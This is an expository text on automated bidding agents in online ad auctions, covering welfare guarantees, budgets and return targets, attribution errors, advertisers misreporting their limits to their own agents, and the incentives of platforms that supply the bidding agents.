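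A's complaint about slot 2 cannot arise in this setting, because an agent that uses one multiplier in a first-price auction gets the same return on every slot it wins. A maximum bid and a return target therefore set the same limit. But an advertiser's marginal return can be lower than her average return, because her own spending raises prices.

Suppose two advertisers compete for the same kind of ad view, and each states a budget but no maximum bid. Their agents spend everything and split the views in proportion to the budgets. Against a rival budget of $1, a budget of $9 buys 90% of the views and a budget of $99 buys 99%. The first 90 percentage points cost 10 cents each, and the next nine cost $10 each.

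If the price of all the views together is p and an advertiser holds a share x of them, increasing her share slightly costs her p/(1 − x) per unit of share. This is ten times the going price when she holds 90% of the views. When she holds 10%, it is only about 11% more than the going price, so she can nearly ignore her own effect on the price.

Feng and colleagues proved that liquid welfare is at least half of the best possible whenever each advertiser has chosen a definite instruction and none would gain by changing hers. (Economists call this a pure equilibrium.) The proof for a single kind of ad view shows why complicated wishes do so little harm. Take an advertiser who can afford to spend more and who has a share x, although the best allocation would give her a larger share x*. She hasn't raised her budget, so a little more must be worth at most p/(1 − x) per unit to her. Further views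 are worth no more than that, so what she is missing is worth at most

(x* − x) · p/(1 − x) ≤ x* · p.

The inequality holds because x* is at most 1. Her loss is therefore at most the price of the views that the best allocation would give her. An advertiser who has spent all she can afford, or who already has her best share, adds nothing to the loss. The total loss is at most the total payments, which are at most liquid welfare, as in the proof for agents with return targets.

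The loss can come close to half even if every advertiser states her true limits. Suppose one advertiser values all the views at $100 but has only $1, and another values them at $1 and has plenty of money. The first advertiser's agent takes everything for $1, and liquid welfare is $1. If she had received 1% of the views, worth $1 to her, and the other advertiser had received the rest, worth 99 cents to him, liquid welfare would have been $1.99.

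Some markets have no pure equilibrium. In one example, two advertisers have 50 cents each, and each values her favourite slot at $1 and the other at 50 cents. If each has her favourite, the one who pays at least as much as the other can cut her budget to half the other's price and still keep her slot. Every other division also gives one of them a reason to change. A mixed equilibrium, in which advertisers may choose their instructions partly at random, always exists, and its expected liquid welfare is at least a quarter of the best possible. The true worst case could be better, because the worst known example of a mixed equilibrium loses only half. The same guarantee holds when advertisers know only the probabilities of each other's possible preferences.

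### Why budgets matter more than maximum bids

The same guarantees hold if advertisers can state only a budget. If they can state only a maximum bid or a return target, the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of advertisers.

In a round-number version of Feng and colleagues' example, 100 small advertisers have 50 cents each, and each values the whole slot at $10,000. Two larger advertisers have $1 each. Each of these two values the slot at $2 nearly all the time but occasionally has no use for it. If the small advertisers shared the slot equally, each would get $100 of value and contribute her full 50 cents to liquid welfare, for a total of $50.

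Now suppose advertisers can state only a maximum bid. The two larger advertisers state $1 and usually share the slot, so liquid welfare is about $2. On an ordinary day, a small advertiser who also stated $1 might win a share she could afford. But on a rare day when neither larger advertiser wanted the slot, she would win all of it and owe $1, twice what she has. In the model, this is ruinous, so the small advertisers all state 50 cents and almost never win anything. With 1,000 small advertisers, the best possible liquid welfare would be $500, but the equilibrium would still give about $2.

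A small advertiser could avoid this danger by stating a budget of 50 cents and no maximum bid. On an ordinary day her agent would buy half the slot, worth $5,000 to her, and on a rare day it would still spend no more than 50 cents. A maximum bid limits the price of each click, but her bill also depends on how many clicks she wins, which she can't predict. Few real advertisers would be ruined by going over budget once, so the example exaggerates the loss. But an advertiser who can't limit her total bill still has a reason to bid too cautiously on ordinary days.

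This only appears to contradict Lawson's advice against budgets. A firm can lose profit by fixing its budget once a year without looking at returns, but the advertisers in the model choose their budgets knowing what each amount would buy.

### Whether simple instructions are good enough

Feng and colleagues conclude that simple instructions are sufficient for good market outcomes even when advertisers want complicated things. This is the best reply to the view that agents need far more detailed briefs. The result holds for any number of advertisers with any mixture of the preferences in the model, but it depends on several assumptions about auctions and advertisers, and "good" means only that the outcome in a pure equilibrium is at least half as good as the best possible one.

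The theorem holds only if the auctions are first-price and the agents reach their equilibrium. Second-price auctions can have several equilibria for the same limits, and Feng and colleagues leave them for future work. We therefore can't rely on the theorem for an agent that buys slot 2 with the surplus from slot 1.

Advertisers also have to choose the right budget, which requires knowing how each possible amount would change every other agent's bids and therefore prices. A large firm might learn this by trial and error, but the owner of a bicycle shop is more likely to enter a round number and never change it.

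An advertiser's preferences must depend only on the total payment and the number of clicks, where a click can stand for a sale or a sign-up. Each extra click must also be worth no more than the one before. The first requirement excludes a business owner who wants new customers rather than her regulars. The second excludes a new dating app that is useless in a town until a thousand people have joined.

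Like the guarantee for agents with return targets, this one does little to protect an individual advertiser. Suppose two advertisers each value a slot at $10. In one equilibrium of the metagame, each states a budget of $2.50, gets half the slot and makes a profit of $2.50. In another, one states a maximum bid of $10 and no budget, the other states a budget of $10 and wins the whole slot, and neither makes a profit. Liquid welfare is $10 in both equilibria, even though both advertisers are worse off in the second.

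### Sales that would have happened anyway

All these results also assume that the agent counts the right thing. The agent bids on predicted clicks or sales, and the advertiser later judges the campaign by the sales the platform credits to the ads. A common rule, last-click attribution, credits a sale to the last ad the customer clicked, if the click came within a set period such as seven days. But the advertiser gains only from sales the ads caused, meaning sales with the ads minus sales without them. A customer who searches for a shop by name, clicks on the ad at the top and buys a helmet might have bought it anyway through the free link below.

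An invented campaign shows how an incomplete instruction misleads a faithful agent. A bicycle shop owner earns $40 on each sale before paying for ads. She asks the agent for as many sales as possible at an average advertising cost of at most $20 per sale.

| Search | Cost of ads | Sales credited | Sales caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's name | $100 | 20 | 1 |
| "Road bike" | $100 | 5 | 4 |
| "Outdoor gifts" | $400 | 5 | 5 |
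| Total | $600 | 30 | 10 |

The shop lost $200, because the ads cost $600 and caused ten sales worth $400 in total to the shop. By the credited figures, however, the agent met its target exactly and the shop made $600. The ads on the shop's own name did the most damage. They cost $100 and caused only one extra sale, and their low credited cost of $5 per sale allowed the agent to pay $80 per sale for "outdoor gifts". If the agent had bought only the "road bike" ads, the shop would have made $60.

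Experiments at eBay are the classic evidence that such errors can be large. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports that eBay stopped buying ads for searches containing its own name on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, but kept buying them on Google for comparison. Free search results picked up 99.5% of the lost clicks, and the ads had no measurable short-term benefit. For other searches, eBay switched off its Google ads for 60 days in about 30% of US regions, chosen at random, and compared sales there with sales in the remaining regions. The return on investment was −63%, or about 37 cents back for each dollar spent. The ads did influence new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on frequent customers, who would have bought anyway.

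These figures come from a well-known company that people could easily find without ads. A small shop whose rivals advertise on its name might lose real customers if it stopped advertising. The experiments are also more than ten years old, but recent evidence from a different kind of advertiser points the same way. In *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared the number of new users credited to TikTok's ads for its own app with the number the ads actually brought in, using 18 rounds of experiments in up to eight markets. They give detailed figures for two markets, with two advertising channels and two rounds in each. The credited numbers were 179% to 334% higher than the numbers measured by experiment, so of every 100 users credited to the ads, the ads had brought in only 23 to 36. An agent that met a target of $10 per credited user would be paying $28 to $43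 for each user the ads brought in.

An advertiser can correct for inflated sales figures by changing her target cost per sale only if every ad's figures are inflated by the same factor. If she knew that only a third of each ad's credited sales were real, she could divide her target by three, and the agent would then choose the right ads. In the bicycle shop's table, however, the credited figure is 20 times too high for the shop's name and exactly right for "outdoor gifts". A stricter target would make the agent drop "outdoor gifts" first and the shop's name last.

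The errors seem to differ a great deal between campaigns. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, analysed 2,226 advertising experiments on Meta's platforms. Last-click attribution accounted for only 19% of the variation between campaigns in the sales the ads caused per dollar. It can also understate an ad's effect, because it misses people who see the ad and buy later without clicking. The errors affected decisions less than the 19% suggests, because a manager who keeps or drops a campaign needs to know only whether its return is above some threshold. For such decisions, last-click figures disagreed with the experiments in 12% to 20% of campaigns. A bidding agent has to set a bid for every slot, so the size of the estimate matters too.

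Better prediction doesn't solve the problem unless it is based on experiments. Li and colleagues tested a machine-learning model that estimated from each device's data how likely its owner was to have joined TikTok anyway. In the same detailed comparisons, it always overestimated the effect of one channel, by up to 58%, and always underestimated the other, by up to 75%. An agent using these estimates would have spent too much on the first channel and too little on the second. A simple model they trained on earlier experiments had errors between −7% and 10% in later ones. After TikTok began budgeting with the corrected figures, the share of credited users who would have come anyway fell by about 15 percentage points. There was no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed. The correction is also less certain for a single campaign than for a whole channel, because the experiments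 measured only channels.

Gordon and colleagues' method also learns from experiments and applies the result to campaigns that had none. It accounted for 88% of the variation, against 19% for last-click attribution, but only 72% for advertisers whose campaigns were not in its training data. It also needs many experiments, and accounted for only 37% when it had 50 to learn from. Amazon and Meta already use similar methods. A bicycle shop can't run hundreds of experiments, so it has to rely on the company that sells it the ads to estimate how many sales they caused.

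## When it pays to mislead your own agent

The owner of the bicycle shop wanted things that a budget and a target can't express. But a company that only wants as much value as $20 will buy can tell its agent exactly that by entering a budget of $20. Even so, it can sometimes get more value by entering $10.

### The game between principals

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, gave a general account of how this can happen. Each principal enters a private figure, such as a budget, a value or a production cost, into her own agent. The agents then play against each other for many rounds, and each does what is best according to the figure it received. A principal's payoff is her average result over all the rounds, measured by her true figure. The principals are therefore playing a game of their own, the metagame, in which their moves are the figures they enter.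 Kolumbus and Nisan call it manipulation-free if truthful entries are an equilibrium, meaning that no principal gains by lying while the others tell the truth.

Not every metagame is manipulation-free, even though the agents in this model minimise regret and so, in the long run, each responds well to what the others do. The others' behaviour depends partly on the principal's own agent. If she changes her entry, her agent acts differently, the others adjust, and her agent ends up facing different prices. A faithful agent takes the bids it meets as given, but its principal can account for its influence on those bids when she decides what to enter.

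A lie can also help simply because the agent bids badly. *Incentive Mechanism Design for ROI-constrained Auto-bidding* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes an advertiser that will pay at most $4 per sale on average. It competes for two slots that each bring one sale, and the highest rival bids are $5 and $1. Its agent bids the target the advertiser enters in every auction, so if the advertiser enters $4, the agent wins only the cheaper slot. If the advertiser enters more than $5, the agent wins both for $6, or $3 per sale, which is within the true limit. A faithful agent would have bought both slots with a target of $4, so the lie only makes up for bad bidding. The lies in the rest of this section work on faithful agents.

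### Four slots and a false budget

*Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2024) gives an example with two advertisers and four slots sold in second-price auctions. Both advertisers want as much value as their budgets allow. Advertiser 1 has $20 and advertiser 2 has $49, and each agent bids using a single multiplier.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
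|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to advertiser 1 | $2.10 | $40 | $30 | $20 |
| Value to advertiser 2 | $1 | $20 | $25 | $100 |

If both enter their true budgets, the agents can settle on multipliers of 0.7 and 0.91. Advertiser 1 then wins slots 1 and 2, worth $42.10, and pays $0.91 + $18.20 = $19.11. Slot 3 would cost it another $22.75, which it doesn't have. Advertiser 2 wins slots 3 and 4 for $35, and adding slot 2 would bring its bill to $63. Neither agent can buy more, so this is an equilibrium.

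Now suppose advertiser 1 enters a budget of $10. The agents settle on multipliers of 1 and about 0.217. Advertiser 1 wins the first three slots, worth $72.10, for exactly $10. Advertiser 2 keeps only slot 4, for $20, and is one dollar short of adding slot 3 for $30. By halving its stated budget, advertiser 1 wins 71% more value.

Advertiser 1 could also have won the same three slots by reporting truthfully. With a budget of $20 and multipliers of 1 and 0.3, advertiser 1 wins them for $13.80 and can't afford slot 4, which would cost $30 more. Advertiser 2 is again one dollar short of slot 3, so this is also an equilibrium.

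| Budget advertiser 1 enters | Multipliers | Slots it wins | Value | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.7 and 0.91 | 1 and 2 | $42.10 | $19.11 |
| $20 | 1 and 0.3 | 1, 2 and 3 | $72.10 | $13.80 |
| $10 | 1 and 0.217 | 1, 2 and 3 | $72.10 | $10.00 |

The lie therefore helps advertiser 1 by ruling out the bad equilibrium. Suppose the agents settled on the bad allocation after advertiser 1 had entered $10. Advertiser 1 would pay 21 times the other agent's multiplier for slots 1 and 2, so that multiplier could be at most 0.476. For advertiser 2 to hold slot 3 with a multiplier that low, advertiser 1's multiplier would have to be below 0.397. But then slots 2, 3 and 4 together would cost advertiser 2 less than $36. With $49 to spend, its agent would raise its multiplier and take slot 2 as well, so the agents can't stay at the bad allocation. Similar arguments rule out the outcomes in which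 advertiser 1 wins only slot 1 or nothing.

Once the agents have settled on the better allocation, advertiser 1 can go back to reporting its true budget of $20. The multipliers 1 and 0.217 are still an equilibrium, because adding slot 4 would bring its bill to almost $32. Advertiser 2 loses a slot worth $25 to it, but liquid welfare is $69 in every row of the table because both advertisers always win slots worth more than their budgets.

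The argument also requires that no agent bid more than a slot is worth. If advertiser 1's agent used a multiplier of 0.54 and the other agent used 1.1, advertiser 1 would win only slot 1. That would be an equilibrium whether advertiser 1 had entered $20 or $10, so the lie would no longer guarantee anything.

### Which auctions reward the truth

Alimohammadi and colleagues call an auction auto-bidding incentive compatible if an advertiser never does better by entering false limits than true ones, whichever equilibria the agents reach. Second-price auctions fail this test because they make truthful bidding optimal only within a single auction. A budget or return target governs thousands of auctions at once, and changing it changes the prices that rivals pay.

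Alimohammadi and colleagues proved that first-price auctions fail as well if agents can bid separately on each slot. They proved the same for every truthful auction that always sells the slot, treats all bidders alike and picks the same winner when all bids are multiplied by the same factor. The proofs use a market with infinitely many tiny slots, where an agent in a first-price auction bids just enough to beat its rival. It pays its rival's bid, as it would in a second-price auction, so the two formats lead to the same results.

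The exception is a first-price auction in which each agent must use a single multiplier. Suppose two sets of multipliers would each keep all the agents within their limits. If every agent uses the higher of its two multipliers, they all stay within their limits, because each pays the same per unit of value as in the set its higher multiplier came from and may lose some slots to rivals that now bid more. So one highest set of multipliers respects everyone's limits, and it is the only equilibrium.

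When one advertiser loosens her limit, the old multipliers still satisfy all the limits, so the new ones are at least as high. Her rivals were already at their limits (or at the highest multiplier the system permits), and a higher multiplier only makes each unit of value more expensive to them. None of them can win more than before, so any slots that change hands go to her. An advertiser who enters less than she can afford therefore gains nothing and may lose slots. There is also only one equilibrium, so she has no bad one to rule out.

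But Alimohammadi and colleagues warn that advertisers may get around the single multiplier by splitting their campaigns. In the example with the $11 equilibrium, slot 1 is worth $10 to advertiser A and slot 2 is worth $1. A could run a separate campaign for each slot, with a return target of 1,000 for the first and 0.0999 for the second. The agents would then bid $0.01 and $10.01, enough to win both slots. A's average return would still be above 1, as A really wants, but both stated targets would be false.

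### Comparing like with like

When the agents may reach several equilibria, auto-bidding incentive compatibility is a very strict test, because an auction passes only if the worst outcome of telling the truth is at least as good as the best outcome of any lie. Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, propose two milder tests. A risk-averse advertiser compares the worst outcomes of truth and lie, and an optimistic one compares the best. They proved that second-price auctions pass both tests for advertisers with a target cost. The result covers any number of advertisers if agents bid separately on each slot, but only two if each agent uses one multiplier for all slots. It also covers only lies that report a stricter target than the real one, since a looser target could make the agent break the advertiser's real limit.

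In an example from Alimohammadi and colleagues, the gain from misreporting depends on which equilibria are compared. Advertiser 1 values three slots at $40, $30 and $20, and will pay at most 60 cents per dollar of value, a return target of about 1.67. Advertiser 2 values them at $10, $13 and $100, and will pay at most 70 cents per dollar. If both report truthfully, their agents can settle on multipliers of 1 and 2.38, and advertiser 1 wins only the first slot, worth $40. If advertiser 1 reports a limit of 40 cents instead, one equilibrium has multipliers of 1.6 and 1.2, and advertiser 1 wins the first two slots, worth $70.

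Alimohammadi and colleagues treat this as the only possible result of the lie, but their argument assumes that advertiser 1's agent never bids below the full value of a slot. An agent that may spend only 40 cents per dollar of value could easily bid less. With multipliers of 0.5 and 2.5, advertiser 2 wins everything for $45, well within its limit. Advertiser 1 would have to pay $25 for the first slot, but its stated limit allows only $16. Advertiser 1 can also end up with nothing if it tells the truth, as at multipliers of 0.6 and 2.5. Its worst outcome is therefore nothing whether it lies or tells the truth. Its best is $70 either way, because multipliers of 1.6 and 1.2 are an equilibrium under the truth as well. An advertiser who compares the worst outcomes with each other, and the best with each other, has no reason to lie here.

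This is only partly reassuring. In the proof for agents that bid separately, Liaw and Zhu construct the bad outcomes by having the winner of a slot bid so much that nobody can take the slot away. In a second-price auction, such a bid adds nothing to what the winner pays, but if real agents don't bid like that, the worst case is a poor guide to what an advertiser should expect. The theorem also doesn't cover budgets. In the four-slot example, with multipliers of at most 1, the advertiser's worst outcome is $42.10 if it tells the truth and $72.10 if it lies, so even a risk-averse advertiser would lie.

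### Two firms that understate their costs

In the four-slot example, the lie matters only because the agents could have settled on more than one outcome. Kolumbus and Nisan also studied a market that has exactly one equilibrium for each pair of entries, so a lie can raise the liar's profit only by changing that equilibrium. In this market, an example of Cournot competition, two firms make the same product, and each has an agent that decides how much to produce. The price in dollars is 1 minus the firms' total output in thousands of units, and each unit costs 50 cents to make.

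Let x₁ and x₂ be the costs the firms enter and q₁ and q₂ their outputs. Firm 1's agent maximises q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂ − x₁), so it does best to produce q₁ = (1 − q₂ − x₁)/2, and firm 2's agent has the matching rule. Solving the two rules together gives

q₁ = (1 + x₂ − 2x₁)/3 and q₂ = (1 + x₁ − 2x₂)/3.

In this market the agents' average output approaches this equilibrium whatever regret-minimising method they use. The table gives the results for three pairs of entries, with profits calculated from the true cost. The fractions are in thousands of dollars.

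| Cost entered | Output | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents by both (the truth) | 167 units each | 66.7 cents | $27.78 each (1/36) |
| 37.5 cents by firm 1, 50 cents by firm 2 | 250 and 125 units | 62.5 cents | $31.25 (1/32) and $15.63 (1/64) |
| 40 cents by both | 200 units each | 60 cents | $20 each (1/50) |

Firm 1's best lie against a truthful rival is to enter 37.5 cents. Its agent then overproduces. If firm 2 still made 167 units, the price would fall to 58.3 cents and firm 1 would earn only $20.83. But firm 2's agent responds to the lower price by cutting its output to 125 units, which more than makes up for firm 1's loss.

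Firm 1's agent could not have achieved this with the true cost. Facing a rival that makes 125 units, it would cut its output from 250 units to about 188 because that is more profitable at that moment. Firm 2's agent would then produce more, and the two would drift back to 167 units each. The false cost keeps firm 1's agent from cutting back.

Firm 2 can lie too. The metagame is in equilibrium when both firms enter 40 cents. Each then earns $20, less than if both had told the truth, but if only one firm went back to the truth, it would earn just $17.78. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Compared with when both tell the truth, the firms lose $15.56 between them, while their customers gain $24.44 from the lower price and higher output.

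Kolumbus and Nisan proved that this pattern is general for two firms with linear demand and constant unit costs. Total output in the metagame's equilibrium is never lower than when both firms tell their agents the truth, and if both stay in the market, neither earns more. But a firm with much lower costs can lie to drive its rival out. Suppose the true costs are 30 and 60 cents per unit. If both firms tell the truth, the lower-cost firm makes 333 units and earns $111. If it tells its agent that its cost is 20 cents, the agent makes 400 units and the price falls to 60 cents, so the other firm can't profit by producing anything. The lower-cost firm's profit rises to $120.

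### An older theory about managers

Economists had studied the same strategy long before anyone used learning agents. Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a person can gain by having an agent with different incentives or rigid instructions negotiate for them. A seller today might similarly give her negotiating agent a higher minimum price than her real one. John Vickers in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in 1987, applied the idea to firms whose owners hire managers. This work became known as the theory of strategic delegation.

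In Fershtman and Judd's model, an owner pays her manager according to a mixture of profit and sales revenue. If p is the price, q the output, c the unit cost and α the weight on profit, the manager maximises

α(pq − cq) + (1 − α)pq = pq − αcq.

This is the profit of a firm whose unit cost is αc. If an owner puts a weight of 4/5 on profit, the manager therefore acts as if a 50-cent unit cost 40 cents. Choosing the weight is equivalent to choosing which cost to report, so the owners are playing the same metagame as the two firms above. They settle on a weight of 4/5, and each firm produces 1/5, or 200 units. In Vickers's model, owners reward managers for output as well as profit. A bonus of 10 cents per unit also makes managers act as if a unit cost 40 cents, and each firm again produces 1/5.

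In the theory of delegation, Fershtman and Judd assume that each manager knows how the rival manager is paid. If the contract were secret, the rival could not react to it, and an owner would gain nothing by distorting her own manager's incentives. This weakness matters less for software, because learning agents can react to each other without access to each other's instructions. Firm 2's agent observes only how much firm 1 produces, round after round, and cuts its own output in response, so firm 1 can profit from its false entry while keeping it secret.

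Whether both firms lose depends on how they compete. Fershtman and Judd also considered firms that choose prices instead of quantities. In that case, an owner wants her manager to charge more than the profit-maximising price, because the rival then raises its price too. Both firms end up with higher profits, at their customers' expense.

### Lies that help both sides

Kolumbus and Nisan give another example in which both principals gain. It can be told as a story about a supplier and a buyer. The supplier chooses between high and low quality, and the buyer between a large and a small order. The supplier's payoffs are:

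| | Small order | Large order |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 1 | 3 |
| Low quality | 2 | 4 |

The supplier gets 1 more from delivering low quality than high quality, whatever the buyer orders. The buyer prefers a large order if the quality is high (4 against 3) and a small one if it is low. If both enter their true payoffs, the supplier's agent learns to deliver low quality, the buyer's agent learns to order little, and the supplier gets 2. The supplier would get 3 if it could commit to high quality, because it would then receive large orders. A faithful agent with the true payoffs can't make that commitment, because switching to low quality would always increase the supplier's payoff.

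Suppose the supplier tells its agent that high quality with a small order is worth 5 instead of 1. The agents then arrive at a mixture of high quality half the time and large orders three quarters of the time. The supplier's true payoff averages 3. The buyer can improve the outcome further by overstating how much it values high quality with a small order. As the supplier's lie grows and the value the buyer reports for that case approaches 4, the agents almost always choose high quality and large orders. The supplier then gets almost 3 and the buyer almost 4, which is more than either gets when both tell the truth.

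The supplier's agent is too good at seizing immediate gains, and lying to it lets the supplier make a commitment that it otherwise could not. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that this kind of lie benefits any player who has one action that is always best but would do better by committing to another, if the agent accepts a wide enough range of entries. In a third class of games, one side wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Either side can gain there if it alone lies, but if both lie as well as they can, they get exactly what they would have got by both telling the truth.

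### Learning agents in a single auction

Kolumbus and Nisan applied the metagame to repeated auctions of a single item in *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021). The principals want profit, unlike the value maximisers in the four-slot example, and each tells her agent what the item is worth to her. The agents have to learn how to bid instead of just bidding that value, and in a second-price auction many bids are equally good.

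Suppose the item is worth 0.5 to one principal and 0.4 to the other. The first agent learns to bid somewhere between 0.4 and 0.5. All those bids win at the same price, so it has no reason to prefer one. The second agent then loses every time, so it has no reason to prefer a bid near 0.4 to a much lower one. The winner therefore pays less than the 0.4 that textbook theory predicts. This gives the losing principal a reason to tell her agent that the item is worth more than 0.5 to her. Her agent then usually wins, and the other agent's losing bids set the price. If those bids average less than 0.4, she makes a profit, whereas she would have earned nothing by reporting her true value.

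With learning agents, the first-price auction is incentive compatible, unlike the second-price auction. The winning agent pays its own bid, so it learns to bid only slightly more than it needs to. If the losing agent bids too little, the winner lowers its bid, which gives the loser a chance to win at a profit and so a reason to bid more. The price ends up close to the lower of the two entered values, which is what a textbook second-price auction would charge, and the principals do best to enter their true values. For the second-price auction, Kolumbus and Nisan found a range of equilibria in the metagame but no natural way to predict which one the principals would reach.

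### Could a real advertiser find the right lie?

One may object that these lies are too hard to work out in practice. In the four-slot example, advertiser 1 would have to know the other advertiser's budget and how much that advertiser values each slot. It would also have to enter an amount between about $9 and $13.70. Above that range the bad equilibrium survives, and below it the good one disappears too.

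Real markets are far larger. In *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, Juncheng Li and Pingzhong Tang proved that even finding an approximate equilibrium of a second-price market with return targets is PPAD-hard. A fast method for every such market would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as computing equilibria of two-player games. An advertiser that can't compute the outcome can't use it to plan a lie.

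But a principal may find a profitable lie by trial and error. If firm 1 in the Cournot example enters 49 cents instead of 50, its profit rises from $27.78 to $28.31. A manager who tried small changes and kept those that raised profit would move towards a larger lie without knowing any theory, and might think of it as tuning the software.

Trial and error is less dependable in ad auctions. A small change to advertiser 1's budget achieves nothing, and in a larger market a change can have unexpected effects. Li and Tang describe an advertiser who shares a slot with a rival and enters a stricter return target, which forces her agent to lower its multiplier. The rival's agent would miss its own target if it took over the whole slot, so it lowers its multiplier too, and a third agent follows. These lower bids make other slots cheaper for a fourth agent, which uses the savings to raise its multiplier.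 That makes some of the rival's slots more expensive, so the rival's agent gives up part of the shared slot to get back within its target. The advertiser asked for a better return and also ends up with more value.

Li and Tang found this example by generating markets at random. They report that such cases are infrequent but not hard to find, both in artificial markets and in bidding data from a large advertising platform. The platform data included only bidders that had survived an earlier selection, and the test followed the agents along only one path of adjustment. The evidence therefore shows that profitable lies exist under realistic conditions, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how common they are.

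It also suggests that advertisers would find it hard to learn from experience. In many of the artificial markets, the same advertiser won nothing in one equilibrium and a substantial amount in another. If an advertiser's sales rise after she changes her target, the change may have caused the increase, or the agents may have moved to a different equilibrium for some other reason. Li and Tang found that even platforms get biased results from simple experiments in second-price markets, because bidders behave differently during a test than they would if the change applied to everyone.

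Competition reduces the temptation to lie. For two advertisers, Alimohammadi and colleagues proved that telling the truth is best if their values are closely enough aligned. Suppose the slots are ordered by the ratio of advertiser 1's value to advertiser 2's, from lowest to highest. It is enough that advertiser 2's values never fall in this order and that the ratio rises ever more slowly. The values are much less aligned in the four-slot example, where advertiser 1's favourite slot is worth half as much to advertiser 2, and advertiser 2's favourite is worth only a fifth as much to advertiser 1.

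From this result, Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that advertisers have little reason to lie when competition for every slot is intense. The proof doesn't cover markets with more than two advertisers, but the conclusion is plausible there too. In Li and Tang's artificial markets, the gap between an advertiser's best and worst equilibrium seemed to shrink as the number of competitors grew, so an advertiser would have less to gain by ruling out the worst one.

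Deliberate lies are therefore probably uncommon, and most likely to come from large advertisers that can afford to test many settings. But an advertiser that can't work out the best lie also can't check whether entering the truth is its best option. In the bad equilibrium, advertiser 1 misses a slot worth $30 that it could have afforded in the other equilibrium. Its campaign statistics would show that the agent had spent $19.11 of a $20 budget and won $42.10 of value, with no sign of the missed slot.

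## When the auctioneer also supplies the bidding agent

Advertiser 1 missed its slot because two faithful agents converged on the wrong outcome. Its campaign statistics would have looked the same if its agent had been working for the company that sold the slots. Google and Meta both sell ad space and supply software that bids for it, so an advertiser with a disappointing campaign can't easily tell whether its agent served it faithfully or favored the seller.

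The two shops each value their favourite slot at $10 and, with both multipliers at 1.6, each pays $9.60. A shop could get the same bill for other reasons. The platform might have worked out how much the shop would tolerate and raised the minimum price to $9.60. Or, in a first-price auction, the shop's own agent might have bid $9.60 when $6.01 would have won. In each case, the shop's report shows that it bought one slot worth $10 for $9.60 and that the agent met its return target of 1.

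Even the agent that overpaid by $3.59 may count as faithful. A value maximiser doesn't count money saved as a gain, so the agent has failed its instructions only if the $3.59 could have helped to buy another slot. When an advertiser gives such an instruction, an agent that belongs to the seller can give the seller money she could have saved, without breaking a rule.

### Predictions, bids and prices in the same hands

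Aggarwal and colleagues, who all work at Google, note in their survey that either the platform or an outside company may own the bidding agent. The agent sets its bids by scaling values that come from machine-learning predictions of clicks and sales. A platform that owns the agent usually makes these predictions as well as running the auction.

Inflated predictions alone can make an agent spend much more of its client's money. The bicycle shop with a return target of 1.25 bought slots A, B and C for $18 and made $6. Suppose the platform had overstated the value of every slot by 25%. All four slots together are worth $28 and cost $28, but the agent would value them at $35, a return of exactly 1.25. It would follow its instructions and buy all four, reducing the shop's profit to zero and raising the seller's revenue from $18 to $28.

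An honest forecasting error would have the same effect. A shop that counts its own sales would eventually notice a 25% exaggeration, but it would struggle to distinguish a 3% exaggeration from normal variation in sales.

Kolumbus and Nisan expect competition to deal with disloyal agents. They argue that if a platform's agent works for the auctioneer, another company should offer advertisers a better one. This is reasonable where outsiders can bid in the same auctions on equal terms and predict sales about as well as the platform does. An outside agent with much poorer data might serve the advertiser worse even if it is entirely loyal.

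### What the seller gains from placing ads well

The platform's interests partly align with the advertiser's. Payments can't exceed liquid welfare while the agents respect their limits. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that the two are equal when every advertiser's budget or return target binds, leaving the agent no slack. Liquid welfare is therefore also the most that a seller who knew everyone's limits could collect. Among value maximisers the limits often bind, because an agent with slack keeps spending as long as it can win something more.

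If a slot moves from an advertiser who values it at $10 to one who values it at $15, and both have binding return targets of 1.25, the platform can collect $12 instead of $8. This gives the platform a good reason to predict sales accurately and to show each ad where it is worth most.

But the platform also collects the whole stated surplus, the difference between what an advertiser says she is willing to pay and what she pays. If the bicycle shop's target were exactly binding, it would pay $24/1.25 = $19.20 for its three slots and keep $4.80. It would keep that much only because the owner set a target above 1. With a target of 1, it would keep nothing, however well the platform placed its ads.

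A binding budget further weakens the interest that the platform and the advertiser share. An advertiser with a $20 budget pays $20 whether her slots are worth $30 or $60 to her, so the platform gains from giving her better slots only if she later spends more as a result. In the previous section's four-slot example, liquid welfare was $69 whether advertiser 1 won slots worth $42.10 or $72.10.

The platform may even prefer the wasteful outcome. The next table continues the example of advertisers A and B, whose agents could settle at a liquid welfare of $11 or $20.

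| Outcome | Liquid welfare | Payments to the seller |
|---|---|---|
| A gets both slots | $11 | $10 |
| A and B each get their own slot | $20 | $1 |
| The same, with a minimum price of $10 on each slot | $20 | $20 |

A seller choosing only between the first two outcomes would take the first. It gains from placing the ads well only if it can also charge for doing so, as in the last row, where neither advertiser is left with any gain. To set those minimum prices, the seller must know what each slot is worth to each advertiser, and a platform that supplies the agents has its own predictions of those values.

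### The cost of charging everyone the same price

A platform would collect the most by charging each advertiser a separate price. In *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms*, Caragiannis, Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026) calculated how much it can lose by charging everyone the same price. In their example, two advertisers want the ad views for the same search term. The first values all the views together at $10 and has a budget of $6, while the second values them at $4 and has a budget of $4. With separate prices, the platform can sell 60% of the views to the first advertiser for $6 and the rest to the second for $1.60, for a total of $7.60. The first advertiser pays two and a half times as much per view as the second. With a single price, the platform can collect at most $6, by selling all the views to the first advertiser.

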